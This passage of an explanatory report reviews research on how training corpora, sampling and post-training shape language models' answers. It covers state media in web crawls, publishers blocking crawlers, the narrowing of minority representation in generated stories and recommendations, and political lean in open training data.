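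Unlike the original tests, the repeat tests leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the researchers' companion website. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions in the comparison of countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, leaving those out makes the results look milder.

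The newer models still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 59 per cent of comparisons. *Model Audit* attributes this to its English answers already being strongly favourable to China. In *Cross-Model Audit*, its odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model. A test for gaps between languages will miss a model that is slanted in all of them. DeepSeek's answers are poor evidence about the influence of web text, since its developers work under Chinese regulation and may have trained it to answer this way.

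The newer models also completed more of the state phrases than the older ones. Part of that rise may come from the test itself, because *Memorization Evidence* reports that only the newer models received an instruction to continue the text without comment. This is less of a problem for the finding that models complete state phrases more often than web phrases, since the instruction applied to both.

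### Why the studies need one another

Each of these results has another possible explanation. OpenAI might have filtered out the official text that appears in CulturaX. A model might reproduce official phrases without those phrases affecting its other answers. Llama 2 may respond to new documents differently than a much larger model would. The gap between Chinese and English answers could come from developers giving their models more safety training in English. The pattern across countries could come from another difference between free and unfree states, such as wealth.

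Together, the results make these explanations less likely. The memorisation test makes it likely that official text reached the commercial models, which a search of CulturaX cannot show. The Llama 2 experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, mostly in the language of the text, and the commercial models have a similar gap between languages. Uneven safety training might explain a gap for China, but it would not obviously produce a larger gap in Turkmen than in Danish. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that media control best explains all six.

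The argument still lacks an estimate of how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state text. Measuring that directly would require training two large models that differed only in whether their corpora included such text, which the researchers consider prohibitively expensive.

### Whether ordinary patriotism explains the gap

A more serious rival explanation is that people who write in a country's language, most of whom live there, may think better of it than foreigners do. A model trained on their blogs and forum posts would then describe the country more favorably in its own language, even if the state had published nothing.

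Part of the Llama 2 experiment fits this account. General Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, even though the researchers had removed pages that matched state-coordinated news. The scripted articles had a stronger effect, but they were also about politics far more often than random web pages are. The matched set of unscripted news avoids that problem, but it too came from state-controlled outlets. The experiment included no Chinese-language political news from an independent press, such as newspapers in Taiwan, which would have helped to separate the influence of the state from that of the language.

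The comparison of countries is stronger evidence against the rival explanation, patriotism. Models do not flatter Denmark in Danish or Norway in Norwegian, though they should if patriotism were enough. The researchers also found no trend toward more positive answers about China and the United States in the languages of less free countries, so models were not simply more positive about everything in those languages.

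People in unfree countries may be more patriotic, or at least write as if they were, which would support the rival explanation. Some are sincere, while others praise the government because criticism is dangerous. But state control creates that danger and also blocks critical articles, and Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of the state's influence. They also cite research suggesting that competition between media outlets increases demand for negative news, so some of the pattern may come from harsh coverage in free countries.

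Political control over what people can publish probably affects what models say about governments, and simple patriotism does not explain the pattern across countries. It is less certain that the text governments themselves publish is the main cause, because silence and self-censorship would push the answers in the same direction. The distinction matters to developers because deleting every state article from a corpus would not recover the criticism that people did not dare to write.

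### State media from 136 countries

The Chinese case depends on an unusually good record of what the government scripted. For other countries, researchers can at least count the pages that state media supply. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb2 for the web addresses of state outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, a collection they call WorldStateMedia.

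Li and colleagues relied on State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets on their funding, ownership and editorial control, and reduced its seven grades to two. "Independent" outlets include public broadcasters such as the BBC. "Controlled" outlets include Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but also Al Jazeera, which belongs to a Qatari state network. The label describes a government's power over an outlet, and Li and colleagues do not judge whether the articles are true.

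State media of both kinds supply very little of the English-language web. Their share of FineWeb's pages was 0.36 per cent in 2013, rose to about 0.6 per cent in early 2017 and fell to 0.19 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues think state media's share of news pages would be a better measure, but they did not calculate it. State media matter much more in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
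| --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure needs care because FineWeb2 contains only 166,000 pages in the language, about 30,000 of them from state media. The controlled share is only 58.5 per cent, and the independent share is zero, because some of the outlets have no label. The "controlled" category also includes outlets that are not Chinese. The 2025 labels put Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that has reported in Uyghur on the internment camps, in the same category as China's Xinhua, so the totals for each language do not separate governments that tell opposite stories.

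Foreign governments can also supply much of the text in a language. Nigeria has tens of millions of Hausa speakers, but its state outlets account for only 323 non-English pages in the collection. Nearly all of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages must come from elsewhere, presumably from public broadcasters such as the BBC.

For Chinese, the share of 0.2 per cent is well below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight's team found most of the official wording on other sites. A count by web address can therefore miss most of the official wording in a corpus.

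Li and colleagues also compared articles from controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets. They had 215,984 English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They used a language model to extract factual statements and sorted these into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of the topics contained statements from the Russian side only. Where both sides covered an event, their wording often differed. In the Russian articles Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while in the Ukrainian ones Russia "annexed" it.

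The imbalance of about 50 to 1 shows how much more English text one government's outlets can supply than another's. It does not describe everything a model learns about Crimea, because a corpus also contains other text on the subject, such as work from Western newspapers and private Ukrainian outlets. In Russian and Ukrainian, the two sides were much closer in volume, and nearly all the topics contained statements from both.

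### What happens when independent publishers block crawlers

Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English pages from state media in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025.

The controlled share jumped sharply twice. It first rose from 36 to 60 per cent between two successive crawls in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent ones held roughly steady. Governments are unlikely to have doubled their output in a few weeks, so a change in which pages Common Crawl visited seems a better explanation. The second jump began in early 2024, when the share rose from about 70 to 81 per cent between one crawl and the next, and continued into 2025.

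Li and colleagues attribute the later rise to publishers opting out of web crawling. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, usually through a text file, and Common Crawl follows such requests. Many publishers object to AI companies using their work without payment. State-controlled outlets have less reason to object, because they depend less on selling their articles and their governments want people to read those articles.

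Approximate page counts, worked out from the published percentages, make the change clearer.

| English state-media pages per crawl | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, mid-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent outlets | 470,000 | 21,000 |
| Controlled outlets | 300,000 | 350,000 |

Controlled outlets had only slightly more pages in the last crawl than in the first, while independent outlets had lost more than 95 per cent of theirs. The rise to 93 per cent therefore came mainly from the loss of public broadcasters' pages. The timing and unevenness of the loss are consistent with these broadcasters blocking crawlers, but Li and colleagues inferred this from the page counts and acknowledge that other changes in the crawl may have affected the trend.

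The labels are also a problem because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year, although government control of outlets changes over time. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 per cent, but ends lower than with the 2025 grades.

The classification of the US Agency for Global Media, the parent body of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, greatly affects how much English state media counts as independent. State Media Monitor moved the agency from independent to controlled in 2025. The United States has more English pages in the collection than any other country, and the decision relabelled 58.3 per cent of them as controlled. Across all countries and crawls, independent outlets supply about 41 per cent of English state-media pages under the 2025 labels. If the American outlets had kept their old label, the figure would be about 53 per cent.

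Those totals also show that the effect on a model depends on which crawls its developer uses. FineWeb's earlier crawls still contain the public broadcasters' older pages, so a model trained evenly on all the crawls would be trained on roughly three controlled pages for every two independent ones. A model that relied on the mid-2025 crawl for recent events would be trained on about sixteen controlled pages for every independent one, unless its developer also paid publishers for their articles or collected news in some other way.

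## The case that models enlarge the gaps in their data

A model trained on three state-controlled pages for every two independent ones will not necessarily give answers in that ratio. Some researchers think models exaggerate whatever is common in their data, so a group that makes up a fifth of the text may appear in a twentieth of the answers, or in none. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that diversifying the training data may not be enough to correct the bias.

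Pretraining alone gives little reason to expect such exaggeration, because at that stage a model does best by matching the proportions in its text. But post-training can later change those proportions, and so can the way a program picks each word of the answer.

### How picking likely words shrinks a minority

After a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a sampling program picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

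Suppose a model is writing a story about a wedding, and the next word will make the couple either Hindu or Muslim. The model gives the Hindu option a probability of 0.8 and the Muslim option 0.2, matching its corpus. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the chance of a Hindu couple becomes

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 = 0.94.

An 80/20 split in the data becomes about 94/6 in the stories. At a temperature of 1 the split stays at 80/20, and at 0 every couple is Hindu.

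The loss is greater when the minority is split into several small groups. If four religions have 5 per cent each, a temperature of 0.5 cuts each to about 0.4 per cent and raises the majority to 98.5 per cent. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. A system that keeps only the top 95 per cent of the probability would never choose an option with 4 per cent if the other option had 96.

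More diverse data still helps in this example, but less than one might expect. At a temperature of 0.5, Muslim couples would have to make up a third of the relevant text to appear in 20 per cent of the stories.

Someone who asks for a single story cannot notice this, because a Hindu wedding is a reasonable choice for any one story. The omission shows up only when somebody collects hundreds of stories and counts.

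### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training can have a similar effect before any sampling takes place. In a common form of it, developers train a model to produce answers that earn a high reward, a score that stands for what human raters prefer, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

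new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose raters score the Hindu version of the wedding story just 0.1 higher than the Muslim one. If β is 10, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and the Hindu version takes 92 per cent. If β is 30, it takes almost 99 per cent. A slight preference among raters can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that nobody disliked.

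The formula boosts whichever answer has the higher reward, whether or not it is common. If the raters had preferred the Muslim version by the same 0.1, a β of 30 would have given it 83 per cent of the stories. But raters seem to prefer typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favour responses to which an untuned model assigned higher probability, even when the responses were equally correct.

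Dierking and colleagues tested how rewarding models for one view affects their handling of the opposing view. They trained copies of three models to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions, where the two answers reflected opposing values such as individualism and collectivism. With the simplest training method, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics they had not trained on. They also became worse at giving the other side's answer when the prompt explicitly asked for it. In most of these failures, the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view. Brief training on that skill alone restored much of what they had lost.

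The experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. Olmo 3, the open model trained on Dolma 3, gives a more realistic picture. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) asked successive versions of the model for 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the variety the model had before post-training.

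| Stage of post-training | Think | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Comparing better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Earning rewards for good performance | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The examples appear to matter as much as the method. Two other models wrote all the examples for Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the version of Think that had already lost 62 points, and the broader examples restored some of the variety. Models that skipped the first two stages kept 93 per cent on average.

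Developers want some of this narrowing, because a model that stops making mistakes will also give more uniform answers. Users may prefer it too. In story writing, a model acting as judge chose the finished versions' stories over the original's more than 97 per cent of the time, although the finished versions' stories were much more alike. The loss of variety is harder to defend on contested questions. On a set of prompts about values and controversies, Think's answers lost 78 per cent of their variety in meaning, and Instruct's became more alike in both position and wording.

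Post-training can also create a default that the corpus never contained. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found at least one of the same 11 words in 88.3 per cent of them. The words include the names Elias and Mara, settings such as lighthouses, and jobs such as clockmaker. They are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data. They occur in the preferred answers that developers probably used, but such stories are a small minority even there. A character that is overrepresented in a model's output therefore did not necessarily dominate the web.

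*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the data, some models produce less varied text than the people they are supposed to imitate and others produce more varied text. It also reports that training on examples can correct either error.

### What counts as a fair share

Studies of variety show that answers become more alike, but they do not identify who goes missing. For that, researchers count how often a group appears and compare the count with a baseline. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, use a simple measure:

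representation ratio = share of the output ÷ share of the baseline.

A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and a ratio below 1 means the group appears less often than the baseline implies. To see how much the choice of baseline matters, suppose a model lists 50 leading scholars in a field and 8 of them, or 16 per cent, are women. The baseline shares here are invented.

| Baseline | Women's share | Representation ratio |
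| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 50% | 0.32 |
| Text about the field's scholars in the corpus | 20% | 0.80 |
| The field's 50 most cited scholars | 16% | 1.00 |

The same list is badly skewed compared with the population but matches the profession's elite perfectly. Only a comparison with the corpus tests whether the model has enlarged a gap, and that should be the filtered corpus the model actually trained on. Developers of commercial models keep that information private, so most audits make a different comparison.

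### Castes, religions and names in stories

Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the castes and religions in the stories with the 2011 census. "General castes" is the official category for people outside the groups that qualify for affirmative action, and it includes the socially dominant castes. Their share of the birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 34 points in Odisha, the smallest gap of the four states. The stories overrepresented Hindus in all four states and in all three kinds of story.

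The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This changed the mix of castes unpredictably. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another birth story left the general castes underrepresented, while in Uttar Pradesh they stayed well ahead. The Hindu majority barely changed except in Odisha, where the new stories often featured tribal rituals without naming a tribe. Odisha's stories also had the most made-up caste names, 18.2 per cent of the total, so some of the added diversity was fictitious.

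Seth and colleagues suggest that the model is "winner-take-all", so that even a small statistical advantage in the data lets one group crowd out the rest. They argue that scarcity alone cannot explain why Muslims almost vanish from the stories, because Muslims make up 14 per cent of India's population and Wikipedia and similar sources contain plenty of text by and about them. The temperature was 1, so sampling did not widen the gap. If the model did enlarge it, post-training is the more likely cause.

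But winner-take-all remains a conjecture, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the proportions in GPT-4 Turbo's training data. If 98 per cent of the wedding scenes set in Rajasthan were Hindu, rather than, say, 80 per cent, then the model copied its data fairly faithfully, and better data would fix most of the problem. One result also contradicts the idea that models always exaggerate the norm. Marriages between broad caste groups were much more common in the stories than they are in India, apparently because the model chose the bride's and groom's castes more or less independently.

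An open model would allow a proper test. Researchers could count Hindu and Muslim weddings in Olmo 3's training corpus, Dolma 3, then collect stories from the model before and after post-training. If the stories matched the corpus before post-training but not after, post-training would be the cause.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* examined an older generation of models in late 2023 and found a similar pattern in stories about Americans. Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, using prompts that never mentioned race. They inferred race from first names, so a character called Sarah counted as 74.9 per cent white, the white share of Florida voters with that name. In stories without a power imbalance, white characters appeared at a median of 1.25 to 1.34 times their share of the population in the US Census. For racial minorities, the ratios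 ran from 0.22, for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent in stories about work, to 0.66. The 0.22 figure uses a baseline built from Wikipedia because the census had no category for that group.

Part of the white excess comes from the choice of names data. White people made up 63.9 per cent of the Florida voters but 59.3 per cent of the census population, so names drawn at random from the voter rolls would produce a ratio of about 1.08. Most of the excess remains unexplained.

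Minority characters became much more common when the prompt called for someone who needed help. In the school stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. Judged only by the number of Latina characters, these stories would look like an improvement, but the models had gone from leaving those characters out to misrepresenting them. This is a reason to treat any single ratio with caution.

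More recent chatbots show traces of the same pattern. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, asked four of them to continue stories about people with various South African names. "Nompilo Tshuma", the name of one of the researchers, led to a character in a poor area whose family had made sacrifices for her, while the Afrikaans name "Schalk" led to a young man with a bursary and an engineering society to join. The study is small, with 112 responses, and has no numerical baseline. A population baseline might even show that the stories reflect real differences, because white South Africans are richer on average. McKenna and Tshuma, however, object that the models give white characters plans and Black characters hardships, whatever the individual might be like.

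### Which authors and scholars a model names

Data about writers has gaps even before a model uses it. Stranisci, Spillo and colleagues (2022), in *The URW-KG*, examined the 194,346 writers born since 1808 who were listed in the public database Wikidata. They classed 91 per cent as Western and 9 per cent as "Transnational", meaning born in a former colony or into an ethnic minority in a Western country. The rule has some odd results, such as counting Italo Calvino as Transnational because he was born in Cuba. Transnational writers accounted for only 5.8 per cent of the listed works, so the database omits their books even more than it omits the writers themselves.

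Those figures describe a source, not a model's answers. A language model that named Transnational novelists 9 per cent of the time would match Wikidata's list of writers and still leave out most of the world's literature. When the researchers added book records from Goodreads, Open Library and Google Books, they had 16 times as many works as Wikidata, so much of the missing information existed elsewhere.

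Chang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models recalled popular novels by white American authors better than novels by Black Americans or by English-language writers from other parts of the world. This is weak evidence that models enlarge gaps, because readers quote and discuss popular novels far more online, and a model that only reflected the amount of text about each book would show the same pattern.

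An experiment on citations rules out that explanation by putting all the necessary text in the prompt. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Jiangen He gave four models the title and abstract of a research paper, along with a list of 20, 30 or 48 works that the paper cited, and asked them to choose the ten most relevant. Only the listed authors' names varied. They were replaced with invented names that were clearly male or clearly female. The list served as the baseline, so if a third of the works on it had female author names, about a third of the selections should too.

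When men were the majority on lists of 30 or more, three of the four models picked men's papers more often than that baseline implied, enlarging the majority already in the list. But when women were the majority, the models mostly chose women's papers at about the expected rate. GPT-4o favoured men's papers even when men were the minority.

No model showed a significant preference on lists with equal numbers of men and women, which is hard to explain if the models simply favour male names. The experiment also ran at a temperature of 0, which turns any slight preference into a fixed choice. A literature-search tool that ran at a higher temperature might show less of the effect.

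Audits of this kind do not always find that models favour the dominant group. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) randomly varied the details of physicians and asked seven models to recommend one. Ratings and price affected the recommendations most, but the models also slightly favoured names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority. Their explanations never mentioned this preference. Developers may have overcorrected slightly when training these models to avoid discrimination. That would fit the formula for rewards, which can boost a minority answer as easily as a majority one.

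The strongest counter-evidence on scholars comes from Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?* They asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM to name 50 important scholars in each of four branches of artificial intelligence, such as machine learning, and compared each list with 50 scholars they had chosen by citations and expert judgment. The models' lists did not differ significantly from the researchers' lists by gender, race or country. All three models named slightly more people from developing countries than the researchers did, though the difference could be due to chance.

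This baseline consists of the profession's elite, who are mostly male and work mainly in rich countries, so a model passes if it accurately repeats the existing hierarchy. Tian and colleagues take this accuracy as a sign that the models add no bias of their own, which is a fair reading for these fields. A critic who cares about whom students hear of could accept the same numbers and still object to the result.

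The test was also weak. With lists of 50 people, if the real list had 10 women and the model named 5, the difference would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The web also holds an enormous amount of text about the leading figures in all four fields. Gaps should be easier to find among historians of East Africa, for example, where a model has less text to learn from.

### Countries that models leave out

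Chatbots show a similar hierarchy when students ask where to apply. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 applicants of 40 nationalities, who also differed in gender and wealth, and asked three small open models to recommend universities for a master's degree. Between 52 and 80 per cent of the recommendations were for universities in Britain or the United States.

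The baseline was a ranking of 1,503 universities, 19 per cent of them in Britain and the United States. Universities in the two countries made up about three to four times that share of the models' recommendations, and more than ten times the countries' share of the world's population, which is about 5 per cent. But the two countries have a larger share of the top places in the ranking, so a baseline that gave more weight to highly ranked universities would shrink the excess. The right baseline depends on what the applicant wants, and these applicants had asked for universities where they had a good chance of getting in.

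Sampling probably contributed to the result, but its effect is too small to account for all of it. The models ran at a temperature of 0.75, which turns an 80/20 split into about 86/14.

Shailya and colleagues report that India was "completely invisible", with a score of zero for all three models. The score is the square root of the product of two measures, how many of a country's universities a model names and how well those universities rank within the country. Two of the models named no Indian universities. Llama named one of the 46 on the list and earned 0.71 on the first measure, but that university scored zero for rank, which made the overall score zero. Leaving out the other 45 is still a serious omission for a country with so many students, but India was not completely absent from Llama's answers.

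Asking the models for universities within reach of the applicant's home did not reliably help. Nigeria's scores rose, but Llama stopped naming any universities in Italy, Japan or Germany, and India and Brazil stayed at zero. The models were small even for their time, and larger ones may well do better.

A model can also mention a country in every answer while leaving out much of what is particular to it. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reports on 50 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The Norwegian stories had fjords and the Israeli and Palestinian ones had olive trees, but almost all of the stories shared a plot in which somebody lives in or returns to a small town and saves it by reviving a tradition. In a story for Ghana, for example, the heroine organises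 a festival because smartphones have made the young people forget the old dances.

Rettberg and Wigers argue that language models amplify common patterns and exclude outliers, which makes plots as well as vocabulary less varied. They compare the stories with human fiction in general terms, not with a measured sample. Their examples also don't establish where the plot comes from. It resembles a Hallmark film, so it may come from American text in the corpus, but the lighthouses make a quirk of post-training seem just as likely.

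### Languages with too little text, or the wrong text

Many languages have so little text online that a model can hardly widen the gap. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* compares the strength of 7,613 languages in daily life with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of text. The baseline is each language's community of speakers, so a corpus that gave every language its exact share of the existing web would still fail by this standard because it would reproduce the web's shortfall.

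*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* puts about 2,000 languages in the same position as Javanese and describes them as having millions of speakers, which is too generous. A language falls into this group if its offline strength is above the median and its online presence is below the median. Because the median language is small, many of the 2,000 must have far fewer than a million speakers. All of them have a mismatch between use and text, but it affects fewer people than the description implies.

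Text collected for a small language may be in another language, because even a tiny error rate in a language classifier can add many wrong pages. Suppose a crawl contains a billion English pages and 10,000 pages in an Andean language. If the classifier mislabels one English page in 100,000 as Andean, it adds 10,000 wrong pages, and half of the "Andean" corpus is English. Errors in the other direction would barely affect the English corpus, since they would add at most 10,000 pages to a billion. Lists of names, menus and garbled characters are especially likely to be mislabeled because they don't closely resemble any language. The dialect classifier that mistook lists of rappers for African American English made this kind of error.

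Machine translation does subtler damage. A shop or an advertising site can translate its pages into a hundred languages at almost no cost, and the results pass a language filter because they are more or less in the right language. If people have written 10,000 pages in a language and one such site adds 40,000, four-fifths of the corpus is machine translation. A model trained on it learns the translation software's mistakes as normal usage. Where human writers and the software use different words, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would turn that 80/20 split into 94/6 in favour of the software's word.

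The content is poor as well as the grammar. Translated pages cover the same subjects as their English originals, so a model can produce passable sentences in a language but learn almost nothing about the people who speak it. In some small languages, much of the remaining text comes from state media. Where even that is missing, the model relies on what it learned from better-covered languages.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* warns of a feedback loop in which speakers who get poor answers in their own language switch to a dominant one and write less online in their own, leaving the next model with even less to learn from. The study compares languages at a single point in time, so it cannot show that this is happening. Machine translation could speed up the loop, because the poor answers can end up on the web and in the next crawl. A larger crawl could make matters worse for these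 languages, because the data is short of writing by people who speak them, and the easiest text to find is bulk translation.

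## Whether a corpus's slant survives later training

Post-training can change a model's answers so much that a slant in the corpus might disappear before anyone uses the model. In 2020, researchers mostly tested models that had only been pretrained, so the early evidence shows what those models wrote without post-training but cannot settle whether a slant survives it.

### What models wrote before post-training was common

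Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, split 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had five models complete each first half 25 times. Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the completions. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic completion for half of the harmless openings. GPT-1, which was trained on books instead of web pages, did so for 60 per cent, the highest share of the five models.

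These figures depend heavily on the 25 attempts. If every opening carried the same risk *p*, the chance of at least one toxic completion would be

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵,

which reaches 0.5 when *p* is only 2.7 per cent. The actual average must have been somewhat higher, because some openings were riskier than others. Perspective also overrates the toxicity of sentences that mention minorities, as Gehman and colleagues acknowledge.

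In the same study, researchers continued the pretraining of GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents, using harmless text for one copy of the model and toxic text for another. The original model wrote something toxic for 48 per cent of the harmless openings. That figure fell to 23 per cent after training on the harmless documents and rose to 77 per cent after training on the toxic ones. Blocking a list of swearwords from the original model's output reduced the figure only to 43 per cent.

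Also in 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse gave GPT-3 prompts modelled on extremist writing and found it much better than GPT-2 at producing similar text. Their prompts supplied the ideology, so the test didn't show whether GPT-3 would write such text by default.

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 complete the neutral opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. Violence was significantly less common when the prompt named other religious groups. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 had apparently learned a general association between Muslims and violence and was not reciting a few memorised headlines.

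### The same test after post-training

OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further to make its answers less toxic and biased, and called the result InstructGPT. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports 600 InstructGPT completions of openings about Muslims, Christians and Hindus. Only 3 per cent of the completions about Muslims were violent, or about six if the three groups had equal shares, and none of the completions about Christians or Hindus were.

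The drop from 66 to 3 per cent is too large to be explained by how violent completions were counted. In 27 per cent of the newer model's violent completions, the people named in the opening were not the attackers. If the same share applied to the original GPT-3, about 48 of its 100 completions would still have portrayed Muslims as violent.

But post-training had hidden the association between Muslims and violence more than removed it. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) replaced the names of religions with personal names common among their followers, and the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. Muslim names triggered a significant bias that the word "Muslim" had barely triggered. ChatGPT, a later model, showed a bias many times stronger, whether the prompts named religions or people.

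The result for names fits the idea that a slant from the corpus can survive later training. Developers may train a model to be careful around the word "Muslim" without affecting what it associates with "Mohammed". The ChatGPT result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had changed both the model and its training, and outsiders could not inspect either set of data. Still, it shows that a new round of post-training does not always leave less of the bias than the last.

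### Political text in open training data

With an open model, researchers can compare the data at each stage of training with the model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose open models whose corpora do not overlap. For Olmo 3, they also had the post-training data, which included example answers and pairs of better and worse answers.

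The researchers sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each set, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. When one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's.

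The table also gives the correlation between the stances in each dataset and those of the model its developers trained on it.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
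| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Paired answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, but the exact ratios are uncertain. On American news articles that people had labelled, the two models identified 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted left-leaning documents.

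The models also labelled 14 per cent of neutral articles as political. The error rate should be lower in a corpus, because most web pages are further from politics than news stories are. But about 94 per cent of the Dolma 3 sample was neutral, so if the models wrongly labelled even 1 per cent of neutral documents as left-leaning, these would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. A second check, on web documents, included no neutral ones, so it could not detect this error. The instructions may also have encouraged the error, because they gave "estate tax", the tax's official name in the United States, as an example of left-leaning wording.

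Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from a list of 94 American news outlets. In Dolma 3, about 85 per cent of the matching pages came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning, so a large left-leaning majority was likely whatever the corpus contained.

The lean is strongest in the post-training data, where documents often concern stereotypes, inclusion and respect. Many of these probably show a chatbot declining to write something offensive. If the classifier labelled such refusals left-leaning, part of the six-to-one ratio reflects safety training more than positions on taxes or welfare.

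### A left-leaning average and a right-wing fringe

This finding is compatible with the audit by Nikolaev and Mattheis, in which nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, because the two studies measure different parts of the corpus. Right-leaning documents make up about 1 in 46 of the Dolma 3 sample, while Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about 1 in 2,000 documents in an earlier version of Dolma were extremist or hateful. At that rate, even if all the extremist or hateful documents were right-wing, they would make up only about 2 per cent of right-leaning text. The rest would be ordinary conservative writing about taxation, gun laws or Christianity.

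Deleting the extremist documents would therefore barely change the overall balance. If right-leaning documents fell from 2.17 to 2.12 per cent of Dolma 3, the ratio of left to right would rise from 1.77 to 1.81. A model could lean left on welfare and still repeat a far-right story about a subject that few other people have written about, and a test on broad policy questions would not detect this.

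Publishers who block crawlers may be making new corpora more partisan in both directions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 18.5 per cent of politically balanced sites block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 7.3 per cent of hyperpartisan left-leaning sites and 7.0 per cent of hyperpartisan right-leaning ones. Because the two partisan rates are so close, blocking is unlikely to explain the excess of left-leaning text.

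The older corpus C4 has a similar lean on social questions. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, using language models that judged the text from several assigned political perspectives. It found that the text leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights but was fairly balanced on economic topics. Ceron and colleagues found that documents in all their datasets opposed free-market policies more often than they supported them. The studies defined their topics differently, so the results may not conflict.

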